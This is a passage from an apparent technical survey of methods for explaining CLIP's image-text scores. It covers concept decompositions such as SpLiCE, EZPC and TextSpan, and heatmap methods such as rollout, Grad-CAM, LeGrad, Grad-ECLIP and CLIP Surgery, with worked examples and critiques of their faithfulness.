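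This approach assumes that CLIP combines concepts by adding their embeddings. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues pasted two pictures into opposite corners of a blank image and approximated the combined image's embedding with a weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings. The best weights were close to equal, as expected, and the cosine similarity between the sum and the true embedding was about 0.76. For two sentences joined end to end, it was 0.88. Addition is therefore a fair approximation, though a rougher one for images than for text.

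### Multiplying image and class, concept by concept

SpLiCE solves a new problem for every picture. The method that Ozdemir and colleagues propose, EZPC, learns one direction $a_j$ per concept and uses it for all pictures and all classes. It measures how far the image points along each direction, does the same for the class text, and multiplies the two numbers:

$$\hat s=\sum_j (v\cdot a_j)(t\cdot a_j)$$

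A concept contributes a lot to the score when the image and class-name embeddings both point strongly in its direction. Looking up an explanation adds about 0.1 milliseconds to the 5.8 milliseconds CLIP takes per image, whereas the full SpLiCE calculation took 339 milliseconds.

The rebuilt score $\hat s$ doesn't automatically equal CLIP's score $v\cdot t$. With the raw word embeddings as directions, accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, was about 1%. EZPC therefore trains the directions with two losses. One keeps each direction near the embedding of its phrase, and the other makes the softmax over classes resemble CLIP's. With the second loss alone, combined accuracy equalled CLIP's 69.3%, but the directions moved away from the embeddings of their phrases. With both losses, combined accuracy was 68.2%. The gap was wider on the full ImageNet, where EZPC reached 48.1% and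 CLIP 53.0%.

An explanation of CLIP should reproduce CLIP's mistakes too, so agreement with CLIP is a better measure than accuracy. EZPC chose the same class as CLIP for 92.9% of ImageNet-100 pictures and 72.4% of ImageNet pictures. For more than a quarter of the ImageNet pictures, the listed concepts therefore explain an answer that CLIP didn't give. Ozdemir and colleagues also report a tiny difference between the softmax distributions of EZPC and CLIP, but their formula leaves out the usual factor of 100, so both distributions are nearly flat and bound to be close.

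### Removing the top concepts from a sum

Ozdemir and colleagues call EZPC's explanations faithful by construction. That is true of EZPC's own classifier, whose score is the sum of the listed terms. To show that CLIP relies on the same concepts, they ran a removal test on 5,000 pictures from ImageNet-100. For each picture, they subtracted the largest concept products from the class score. Removing the top concept lowered the score by 0.03 on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by 0.23. Removing the top ten also changed the predicted class in 16.9% of pictures, compared with 1.4% for ten random concepts. They conclude that CLIP uses these concept directions causally.

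Most of this result follows from arithmetic. The test selects the largest terms, which are therefore positive, so removing them lowers the score. The reported drop is the average size of the terms removed. Ten random terms are mostly small, and some are negative, so removing them barely changes the score. Any list of unequal numbers would pass this test, even if someone had shuffled the concept names.

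The changed predictions are somewhat more informative, because they depend on how large the terms are relative to the margins between classes. But the test changes $\hat s$, not CLIP, so its results apply to CLIP only to the extent that $\hat s$ tracks $v\cdot t$. Ozdemir and colleagues ran it on the dataset where the two agree best. A more direct test would remove a concept's direction from the image embedding and recompute CLIP's scores for all the classes.

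The paper's other figures suggest another problem with showing people only the top ten concepts. On ImageNet-100, an average of 490 concepts per picture contributed more than 0.01 each, or at least 4.9 in total. The top ten contributed about 0.23, less than a twentieth of the positive evidence. The rest came from hundreds of small terms, some of them offset by negative ones. Ozdemir and colleagues reply that explanations need a ranking, not sparsity. A ranking seems enough to show which concept contributed most, but not to explain why the model labelled a picture "boat".

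### Splitting the encoder by attention head

SpLiCE and EZPC both start from the finished embedding. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split it by where in the image encoder it came from. Since every layer adds its output to the class token's vector, and an attention layer's output is a sum over heads and patches, the image embedding before scaling to length 1 is

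$$v=\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{l,h,i}+\text{the remaining terms}$$

where $c_{l,h,i}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ contributed from patch $i$. The remaining terms come from the class token's starting vector and from the small networks that follow each attention layer. Every piece lies in the same space as the text embeddings, so anyone can score it against a phrase. Unlike a list of words, this split is exact, provided one treats the encoder's normalisation factors for the picture as constants.

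To find the pieces that matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced pieces with their averages over ImageNet's validation pictures, which removes the information specific to each picture. Doing this to the direct contributions of all the small networks in a ViT-L model lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 74.1%. Doing it to every attention layer except the last four also had little effect, so they only had to name the 64 heads in those four layers.

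Their naming procedure, TextSpan, works on one head at a time. It takes the head's outputs for many pictures and a pool of 3,498 short descriptions written by ChatGPT. It picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the outputs, removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. When each of the 64 heads was limited to a list of 60 descriptions and everything outside those heads was replaced with averages, accuracy was still 72.8%. Pools of common English words or random vectors gave lower accuracy at every list length.

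For some heads, the top descriptions share a clear theme. One list has "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval" at the top, another has colours, and a third has numbers of people. Other lists have no obvious theme, such as one topped by "an image of samoa", "Urban nostalgia" and "A photo with the letter K". Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may track no single property, that the pool of descriptions may lack the right one, or that several heads may only make sense together. Even when the theme is clear, a person has to read the list and decide that the theme is "shapes". *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) adds a consistency score for how well a head's descriptions fit its assigned label.

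The sum counts only what each piece writes directly into the final vector. If an early layer detects the edges of a sail and a later head uses them, the result is counted as the later head's contribution. The first 20 layers can therefore matter even if their direct contributions are small.

### Descriptions that both encoders share

In *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2024) describe the image and the predicted class separately in the same vocabulary and look for overlap, rather than splitting the score. On the image side, they group the most prominent patches into parts, such as a dog's snout or ears. They draw a red circle around each part or blur everything else, embed the altered picture, and match it to one of 4,229 descriptors written by a language model. On the text side, they take the descriptors closest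 to the class name. For a picture of a bluetick coonhound, the snout appears in both lists.

This is a sensible way to find what the two encoders have in common, but it doesn't show that the snout affected the choice, since a descriptor can be just as close to every rival class. Sammani and Deligiannis found that adding descriptors from their image side to the prompts raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 3.75 points, so the descriptors are relevant to the classes. But adding them changed the classifier, so the result doesn't show what the original classifier used.

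To compare 13 CLIP models, they turn the overlap into a number, the mutual information between the image list $D_v$ and the class list $D_y$:

$$I=H(D_v)+H(D_y)-H(D_v,D_y)$$

Their derivation takes the entropy $H$ of each list to be the logarithm of its length, and the joint entropy to be the logarithm of the number of shared descriptors. For two lists of eight descriptors, using base-2 logarithms, two shared descriptors give $I=3+3-1=5$ bits and four give $3+3-2=4$. More overlap lowers the value when it should raise it. (The last line of the derivation has a plus sign where the definition has a minus.) True mutual information between two such lists couldn't exceed 3 bits.

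Sammani and Deligiannis's main measure has the same problem. They remove image descriptors one at a time, most important first, recompute $I$ after each removal, and take the area under the resulting curve. Among seven vision transformers, the area rose with accuracy, from 3.61 for a model with 61.7% accuracy on ImageNet to 4.62 for one with 76.2%. The pattern doesn't hold across designs. A ConvNeXt model with 71.2% accuracy had an area of 3.19, below the 3.23 of a ResNet with 58.4%, and they limit their claim to models of the same design. The lists of shared descriptors seem more useful than the area.

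### Dictionaries learned from the data

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary instead of taking it from a list of words. This small network turns a vector from inside CLIP into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from the nonzero ones. Someone then names each feature by looking at the images that activate it most or by assigning it the nearest word in a vocabulary. The features don't have to match a fixed vocabulary, but naming them involves guesswork.

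Researchers still dispute whether each feature stands for one thing. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies that question this, and others that question whether the features do better than simple baselines when data are scarce or noisy. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) removes the CLIP features that matter most to a trained classifier and checks whether the loss of accuracy is related to a feature's single-meaning score. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) argues that a full description of a feature needs more than its subject, and separately measures how much the feature depends on context.

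*Sparse CLIP* (2026) skips the autoencoder and trains CLIP itself to produce long embeddings that are mostly zeros. It reports that these embeddings are about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features, cover text as well as images, and keep accuracy competitive. Because this produces a new model, it can't explain the decisions of an existing CLIP model. Another method rotates the main directions of variation in ordinary CLIP embeddings until each has a clearer theme. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) finds that the rotated directions group pictures more sensibly than the unrotated ones, though its evidence for this is a visual comparison of two concepts.

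### The dictionary decides part of the answer

A method can only name concepts that are in its dictionary. If the right concept is missing, the solver picks a more general one or combines several poor substitutes, as *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) points out, and the output doesn't show that this has happened. Gaps in the dictionary can be systematic. Bhalla and colleagues excluded captions of unsafe images from their word counts, but *From Weights to Concepts* finds directions in CLIP for nudity and violence. To address such gaps, it uses a pool of more than 1.3 million concepts from ConceptNet, a public network of general knowledge.

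In response, Bhalla and colleagues built a second dictionary in the same way from COCO's captions. At 10,000 words, the two gave almost identical accuracy and reconstruction. A dictionary written by a language model did significantly worse. EZPC's agreement with CLIP on ImageNet-100 rose from 69% with 250 random concepts to 89% with 1,000 and 93% with 4,751. A large dictionary of common words is evidently enough to rebuild the embedding. But equally accurate dictionaries can give different explanations, because they can rebuild the same vector with different words.

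The same thing can happen within one dictionary. Suppose we use the three concepts above to decompose a second photograph with $z=(0.77,\,0.57,\,0.29)$, whose cosine with the first is 0.96. The separate score for water falls only from 0.80 to 0.77, but its weight in the decomposition drops from 0.60 to 0.27, while the weight for lake rises from 0 to 0.37. The solver reaches a lower objective by representing some of the water as "lake", so the drop in weight doesn't mean that more than half the water has gone.

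*What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) applies SpLiCE to class texts before and after prompt learning, a kind of training that replaces the words of a prompt with freely adjustable vectors. Averaged over 11 datasets, only 1.6 of the original top ten words stayed in the top ten. For the satellite-image class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" fell below rank 100, while "defend" and "baseman" entered the top ten. Kamiya and colleagues acknowledge that correlated words can replace one another, so the solver, rather than the training, may account for part of the change. They also needed about 450 words to reach a cosine of 0.98 with the learned text, so the top ten words are only a fraction of the solution.

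Peirone and colleagues attribute this problem to solving for each picture separately. Their method, GRACE, learns a single mapping from images to concept weights. The mapping is trained to preserve how similar pictures are to one another, rather than to achieve exact reconstruction. Training also rewards similar weights for pictures from the same category, which should make the lists steadier. GRACE achieves a gain of 10.6% on a benchmark of agreement with human perception, which shows that its lists are more plausible, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether they are more faithful.

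### Names that don't fit

EZPC shows how hard it is to check a name. After training, its directions had an average cosine of 0.65 with the embeddings of their own phrases, while the embeddings of two different phrases in the dictionary had an average cosine of 0.69. Ozdemir and colleagues take the 0.65 as a sign that the meaning survived, but by this measure a trained direction is, on average, no closer to its own name than one phrase is to another. It would help to compare each direction's cosine with its own name to its cosines with all the other names.

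EZPC's example pictures are more encouraging. The images that score highest for "a red background" have prominent red tones. In pictures of indigo buntings, the patch that best matched "a blue-gray body" fell on the bird 97% of the time, compared with 2% for "a red face". These concepts were hand-picked, though, and other results look odd. The explanation for the class "cardinal" includes "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs, and the one for "sea" includes a hammock and a paddleboard that aren't in the picture. EZPC multiplies a concept's match with the image by its match with the class, so a concept that goes with the word "sea" can rank high even if it matches the photograph only weakly.

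The obvious name for a head can also be slightly wrong. Some heads in CLIP that might be labeled "reads text" detect the look of writing in a picture, whether or not anyone could read it. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) ranked heads by their response to real words and again by their response to scrambled letter shapes. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 in one model and 0.79 in a larger one.

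Asking people doesn't settle such cases, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg give. In a study by Bhalla and colleagues, users rated SpLiCE's lists as more informative and more relevant to the image than those of two other concept methods. These ratings are again evidence of plausibility.

### Changing the model and watching the answer

A better check is to delete a concept and see whether the right behaviour changes. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities by setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero, then classifying the rebuilt embeddings rather than the original CLIP embeddings. Accuracy at identifying who wore glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. So the two words carry much of the information about glasses in the rebuilt embedding, and little else.

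Researchers have run a harder test of both SpLiCE and the head decomposition on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Models tend to classify these birds by their backgrounds. Bhalla and colleagues trained a classifier on SpLiCE weights, then deleted concepts such as "forest" and "bamboo". Accuracy rose from 48% to 60% for waterbirds on land and fell by one point for landbirds on land. Deleting the concepts had the effect their names suggest, but the test used a newly trained classifier rather than CLIP's zero-shot classification.

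Gandelsman and colleagues intervened on CLIP's own embedding. They used the TextSpan lists to identify heads that seemed to deal with places, then replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages. In ViT-L, accuracy on the worst-handled combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. As a control, they did the same with ten random heads, and the best of five tries reached 57.7%. The control is essential because deleting parts of CLIP sometimes helps for no nameable reason. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) found that removing a single head can raise average recall in image search by up to 1.2%. Replacing the place heads beat the random control by 15.2 points in ViT-L, 5.2 in the smaller ViT-B and 6.3 in the larger ViT-H. This is the best evidence so far that names chosen by reading a list can be used to predict how CLIP's answers will change, but it comes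 from one dataset and one kind of concept.

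## How is a heatmap computed from CLIP?

Heatmaps show which parts of a picture the content of its embedding came from, something lists of concepts mostly leave open. For a vision transformer, a heatmap is usually a grid with one number per image patch. The grid is 14 × 14 for ViT-B/16, a 12-layer model that many of these papers use. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture and, in most methods, rescales it so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1. Rescaling keeps the order of the regions but discards the size of their effects, so the strongest patch would come out bright red even if it changed the score by only 0.0001.

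### Attention weights

The simplest heatmap plots how much attention the class token pays to each patch $j$ in the last layer, averaged over the $h$ heads:

$$E_j=\frac1h\sum_{m=1}^{h}\alpha^{(m)}_{\text{class},\,j}$$

This shows where the class token collects information in its final step. SigLIP has no class token, so *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) plotted the weights of SigLIP's pooling layer instead.

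By the last layer, each patch's vector also contains information from other patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace that information back to the input. Let $\bar A_l$ be the table of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads, with one row for each token that receives information. Rollout mixes each table with the identity matrix $I$ and multiplies the results:

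$$\hat A_l=\tfrac12\bar A_l+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1$$

The identity matrix represents the part of each token that passes through a layer unchanged, since each layer adds its output to the token's old vector. The matrix product adds up all the paths from a patch to the class token, and the class token's row of $R$ is the heatmap.

Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, the hull patch places 0.8 of its attention on the sail patch and 0.2 on itself, while the class token attends only to itself. In the second, the class token attends only to the hull. Raw attention gives the hull 1 and the sail 0. In rollout, the hull's vector after the first layer is 0.4 sail and 0.6 hull, and the class token takes half of that, so the sail gets 0.2 and the hull 0.3. (The class token keeps the other 0.5.)

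Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer text model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out the words one at a time and compared each word's effect on the prediction with its attention value. The rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. On DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, they compared raw attention and rollout with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13. They warn that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. It always splits the credit equally between the old vector and the new information, whatever their sizes, and it leaves out the value vectors and the small networks between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention exchanges information, not of how the hidden vectors change.

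CLIP encodes the picture separately from the text, so neither formula contains the text embedding $t$, and the map is the same for every text. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary classifiers, where rollout doesn't depend on which class scored highest. These maps can show what information the encoder took from the picture, but not why the boat scored higher than the jetty.

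### Bright patches in empty areas

Attention maps of CLIP-style models often have a few very bright patches in featureless parts of the picture, such as a clear sky. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) traced these patches to tokens whose vectors are about ten times as long as those of other tokens. The paper studied them mainly in DINOv2, a model trained on images without text, where about 2% of tokens had these long vectors. The same bright patches appeared in the Base and Large sizes of OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP.

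The long vectors occur where a patch looks almost the same as its neighbours. To find out what they contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the final vector of a single patch. A classifier identified the type of aircraft in the picture 79% of the time from a long vector, compared with 17% from an ordinary one. Long vectors were worse for predicting the patch's position, with 23% accuracy compared with 42% for ordinary vectors. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole picture.

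Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated these tests on a Base-size OpenCLIP model. The long vectors again held more information about the class (69% accuracy against 59%) and less about the patch's own pixels. A classifier found a patch's exact position slightly more often from the long vectors, but its average error was larger. They also found bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps at patches whose vectors were of normal length, so checking the lengths won't catch every artefact.

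An attention map therefore shows which tokens the class token reads from, but it can mislead about where in the image the information came from. If a patch of sky above the lake is bright on the map, the class token is reading from that patch's token, but by that layer the token may also contain information about the boat.

Darcet and colleagues add a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input during training and discard them at the end. With registers, the long vectors disappeared from the patches. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed in their OpenCLIP model (59.9% without registers, 60.1% with them). Other benefits varied by model. On one dataset, a method that finds objects from patch vectors improved from 35% to 55% with DINOv2 but fell from 39% to 37% with OpenCLIP.

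Training with registers means training the model again, but Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found a way to avoid this in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the long vectors first appear after the small network in layer 6, and fewer than ten of that layer's neurons seem to drive them. Jiang and colleagues could move the long vectors anywhere by copying these neurons' activations to other positions. When they moved them into one extra blank token outside the picture, the attention maps became cleaner and zero-shot accuracy stayed at 71.3%. Switching the neurons off instead lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs to store this information somewhere, but it can do so outside the picture.

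### Grad-CAM for a similarity score

Most methods make the map depend on the text by using gradients of the similarity score. The best known is Grad-CAM, which was originally a method for convolutional networks. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) describes its steps for CLIP.

Choose a layer of the image encoder and arrange its activations as a grid, with $A^c_{ij}$ for channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$. A small change in one activation changes the score by about $\partial s/\partial A^c_{ij}$ times that change. Multiplying each activation by its gradient and adding up the channels would therefore give a rough estimate of what each position contributes. Grad-CAM simplifies this by giving each channel a single weight, its average gradient over the $H\times W$ positions:

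$$\alpha_c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^c_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_c \alpha_c A^c_{ij}\Big)$$

A position is bright if it strongly activates channels that tend to raise the score. Taking the maximum with zero removes positions that tend to lower the score.

The text enters through the gradient. If $e$ is the image embedding before CLIP scales it to length 1, so that $v=e/\lVert e\rVert$, then

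$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial e}=\frac{t-s\,v}{\lVert e\rVert}$$

and the chain rule carries this back to the chosen layer.

Here is the whole calculation for an invented encoder with a 2 × 2 grid and two channels, one that responds to sails and one that responds to water:

$$A^{\text{sail}}=\begin{pmatrix}8&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{\text{water}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\6&6\end{pmatrix}$$

The encoder averages each channel over the four positions, so $e=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$. With $t_{\text{boat}}=(0.8,\,0.6)$, the score is 0.96. The gradient with respect to $e$ is

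$$\frac{(0.8,\,0.6)-0.96\times(0.6,\,0.8)}{5}=(0.0448,\,-0.0336)$$

Each position supplies a quarter of the average, so the channel weights are $\alpha_{\text{sail}}=0.0112$ and $\alpha_{\text{water}}=-0.0084$. Before and after removing negative values, the map is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.0896&0.0112\\-0.0504&-0.0504\end{pmatrix}\ \rightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}0.0896&0.0112\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The heatmap highlights the sail and leaves the water blank, even though the water supplies half of the score ($0.8\times0.6=0.48$). The water is blank because the cosine depends only on the embedding's direction, and more water would turn the embedding away from the boat text. In this example the values before the cut add up to exactly zero. In CLIP they generally won't, because the layers after the chosen one do more than take an average, and at scores near 0.3 the subtracted term $s\,v$ is much smaller.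 But the gradient still measures what would raise the score, which can differ from what makes up the score.

With the text "water", $t=(0,1)$, the same activations get the weights −0.024 and 0.018, so the heatmap highlights the bottom row and leaves the top row blank. Differentiating the margin $s_{\text{boat}}-s_{\text{jetty}}$ instead of $s_{\text{boat}}$ gives a map of the evidence for "boat" over "jetty", which is often more useful.

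### Which layer?

CLIP's convolutional encoders suit Grad-CAM fairly well because their activations already form a grid. *gScoreCAM*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, reports that the last convolutional layer of the RN50x16 model has 3,072 channels on a 12 × 12 grid. An attention layer then pools this grid into the image embedding.

In a vision transformer, the user has to drop the class token and arrange the patch vectors into a grid, treating each dimension of the vectors as a channel. Only the class token's final vector enters the score, so the patches' gradients at the last layer's output are zero and that output can't be used. Chen and colleagues therefore use the second-to-last layer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues describe recording the output of the encoder's final small network, where the formula should give a blank map, yet their maps aren't blank. Perhaps they included the class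 token's gradient in their average, in which case the map multiplies a nonzero gradient by patch activations that don't affect the score.

Bousselham and colleagues tried different layers of ViT-B/16 and got the best results from layer 8. They also included the class token when averaging the gradients, which helped slightly. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) applied Grad-CAM to the last layer's attention maps instead of its patch vectors. "Grad-CAM on CLIP" can therefore mean several calculations, and a poor result for one may not apply to the others.

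No layer is best in principle. In early layers, a patch's vector still mostly describes its own pixels, but much of the model's processing happens later. Later layers are closer to the output, but their vectors mix in more information from other patches. The best layer also varies between models of the same design. When Bousselham and colleagues measured gradients inside the outlines of objects, the last layer mattered most in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and the second-last in MetaCLIP's model of the same size. Choosing whichever layer outlines objects best selects maps for how plausible they look rather than how accurately they explain the model's output.

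### Testing one channel at a time

ScoreCAM computes the channel weights from test runs of the model instead of from gradients. It enlarges each channel's activation map to the size of the picture and multiplies the two, which darkens the parts of the picture the channel doesn't respond to. It then runs the model on the darkened picture and uses the new score to set the channel's weight. With 3,072 channels, a single heatmap takes 3,072 runs of the image encoder.

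gScoreCAM, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses gradients only to decide which channels to test. It takes the $k=300$ channels with the highest average gradients and computes

$$M=\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{top }k}\text{softmax}_c\big(s(x\odot A^c_{\text{up}})\big)\,A^c$$

where $x$ is the picture, $A^c_{\text{up}}$ is the enlarged activation map and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. This made it about eight times faster than ScoreCAM in practice. The gradient ranking helps only modestly. When Chen and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects in COCO photographs, 20.8% of the boxes were accurate, compared with 18.6% when they picked 300 channels at random.

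Because of the softmax, the channel weights depend on the scale of the scores. If two masked pictures score 0.30 and 0.20 as plain cosines, their channels get nearly equal weights, in a ratio of 1.1 to 1. With CLIP's usual factor of 100, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, and a few channels determine the map. Anyone who reports a gScoreCAM map should therefore state which scale it used.

### Combining attention with gradients

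Raw attention is a poor measure partly because attending to a patch can lower the score as well as raise it. Chefer and colleagues deal with this by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient. Their method, which later comparisons call GAME, computes for each layer

$$\bar A=\frac1h\sum_{m=1}^{h}\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{(m)}}\odot A^{(m)}\Big),\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A\,R$$

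where $A^{(m)}$ is the attention table of head $m$. $R$ starts as the identity matrix, and the class token's row of the final $R$ is the heatmap. As in rollout, the matrix products follow information through the layers.

Suppose two heads attend to the sail with weights 0.4 and 0.6, and the gradients of the boat score are 0.5 and −0.2. A plain average gives the sail 0.5. GAME counts the second head as zero because its attention to the sail lowers the score, so the sail gets $(0.4\times0.5+0)/2=0.10$. Changing the text changes the gradients and therefore the map. But a patch can get a high value only if other tokens attend to it, and in CLIP the attention weights are often concentrated on a few patches, including the bright ones in empty areas.

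LeGrad, the method of Bousselham and colleagues, drops the attention weights and keeps only the gradients. For layer $l$, the value for patch $j$ is

$$E^l_j=\frac{1}{h(n+1)}\sum_{m=1}^{h}\sum_{i}\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^{(m)}_{ij}}\Big)$$

where $n$ is the number of patches and $i$ runs over all the tokens that could attend to $j$. The final map is the average over all layers.

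An attention layer's output for token $i$ is $o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}u_j$, with $u_j$ for the value vector of patch $j$. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{ij}}=\frac{\partial s}{\partial o_i}\cdot u_j$$

This is how fast the score would rise if token $i$ attended more to patch $j$. It can be large even for a patch that the model barely attends to. LeGrad's maps therefore show which patches could have influenced the score, while GAME's maps are closer to showing which patches did.

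LeGrad's score also differs slightly from CLIP's. At each layer, Bousselham and colleagues average all the tokens and compare the result with the text embedding to get $s^l$. CLIP wasn't trained on that comparison, so it may not mean much in the earlier layers. For SigLIP, they use the model's own pooling layer at every layer, which is closer to how the model works.

With SigLIP, every method they tried highlighted the same background areas, whatever the prompt. To fix this, they computed a second map for the empty prompt "a photo of" and set the first map to zero wherever the second exceeded 0.8. This cleans up the heatmap, but it would also erase any real evidence in those areas.

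### Grad-ECLIP

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, start from what the class token receives in the last attention layer, $o=\sum_j a_j u_j$, where $a_j$ is its attention to patch $j$. With the gradient $g=\partial s/\partial o$ as weights, they approximate the score as

$$s\approx g\cdot o=\sum_j a_j\,(g\cdot u_j)$$

Each patch gets one term. A patch contributes if the class token attends to it and the patch's value vector points in a direction that raises the score.

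Zhao and colleagues then depart from the derivation. They found the attention weights $a_j$ so concentrated that most of the map was dark, so they replaced them with looser weights:

$$H_j=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_j\,(g\cdot u_j)\big),\qquad \lambda_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j-\min_m q\cdot k_m}{\max_m q\cdot k_m-\min_m q\cdot k_m}$$

Here $q$ is the class token's query and $k_j$ is the patch's key. Looser weights make more regions visible, but the terms no longer add up to the approximate score.

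GAME, LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP have more in common than their names suggest. For the class token in a single layer with one head, all three use $g\cdot u_j$ and multiply it by something different. GAME multiplies by the real attention weight, LeGrad by 1, and Grad-ECLIP by the loosened weight. (Over the full network they also differ in how they define the score and combine layers.) Suppose the products of query and key for three patches, after the usual scaling, are 10, 8 and 2:

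| Patch | Attention $a_j$ | $g\cdot u_j$ | GAME | LeGrad | Grad-ECLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sail | 0.88 | 0.02 | **0.018** | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| hull | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.04 | **0.03** |
| water | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.00002 | **0.05** | 0 |

The methods use the same numbers, but each gives the highest importance to a different patch. GAME's column matches the approximate score in this one-layer case, but Grad-ECLIP does better than GAME in deletion and insertion tests on the real model.

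Zhao and colleagues also run the last attention layer as a single large head, although CLIP was trained with 12. When they kept the separate heads, the maps also highlighted some of the surroundings, and individual heads highlighted different regions. They prefer the single head because its maps concentrate on the object named in the text. But if CLIP's original heads gather information from the water around the boat, a map that leaves out the water is less faithful to how CLIP processes the image, even though it looks cleaner.

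For images, Grad-ECLIP uses only the last layer, because including earlier layers added noise and worsened its test results. It can also score each word in the sentence by treating the end-of-text token as it treats the class token. For text, it worked best with the last eight layers. For CLIP's convolutional encoders, it uses the attention layer that pools the grid.

### Comparing each patch with the text

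A more direct approach needs no gradients at all. Multiply each patch's final vector by the same matrix that produces the image embedding, scale the result to length 1, and take its cosine with the text:

$$M_j=p_j\cdot t$$

These maps often give the background higher values than the named object. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, rescaled each map to run from 0 to 100, then subtracted the background's average value from the object's. The difference was negative for all five CLIP models on all four datasets, ranging from about −10 to −28. The models included both convolutional and transformer encoders. Lee and Choi's low-ranked object patches fit this pattern.

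Li and colleagues attribute the inversion to self-attention. In the last layer, the patches that best matched the text attended mostly to regions with different content, so patches on the background could take in information about the object and the reverse. Li and colleagues point out that CLIP's training never supervises individual patches, so nothing teaches the queries and keys to link patches of the same object. Their remedy, CLIP Surgery, compares value vectors with one another instead:

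$$\beta_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j(c\;u_i\cdot u_j),\qquad o_i=\sum_j\beta_{ij}\,u_j$$

with $c$ as a scale factor. Each patch now gathers information mainly from patches with similar value vectors, which tend to show the same thing. On one dataset, making this change in the last layer alone moved the difference between object and background from −17 to +29. This is good evidence that attention produces the inverted maps.

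Making the change in several layers at once brought the difference back down to −8, because each altered layer fed the next. To avoid this, Li and colleagues left the original path through the network unchanged and added a second one. The second path adds up the outputs of the modified attention from layer 7 onwards and skips the small networks, whose outputs matched the correct text poorly. This raised the difference to +34.

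The second half of CLIP Surgery removes scattered bright spots. Li and colleagues noticed that an empty text produced much the same spots as a class name, so they subtract what a patch has in common with all the classes. Their formula simplifies to

$$S_{jk}=p_j\cdot t_k-\sum_m\pi_m\,(p_j\cdot t_m)=p_j\cdot\Big(t_k-\sum_m\pi_m t_m\Big)$$

where $k$ is the class to explain and $\pi_m$ is the share of class $m$ in a softmax over the whole picture's scores. They multiply the scores by only 2 in this softmax, so the shares are nearly equal. The result is a map of a margin between one class and the average class. It therefore depends on the list of classes, and "boat" can get a different map when the other classes are kinds of ship than when they are rooms in a house. For a single sentence without rival classes, they subtract the map of an empty text instead.

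The long vectors that Darcet and colleagues found may explain some of the spots. A background patch that stores information about the whole picture could easily match the boat text. But such patches were only about 2% of the tokens in DINOv2, which seems too few to invert a whole map.

In a vision transformer, CLIP's score doesn't use the patches' final vectors, so an inverted map doesn't show that CLIP relies on the background. The class token's vector could depend entirely on the boat even when the patches around the boat match "boat" best. CLIP Surgery corrects the inversion, but its map doesn't show that CLIP relies on the object, because the map comes from a path that CLIP doesn't use to compute its score. Li and colleagues judge the maps by whether they highlight the object, so their results are mainly evidence of plausibility.

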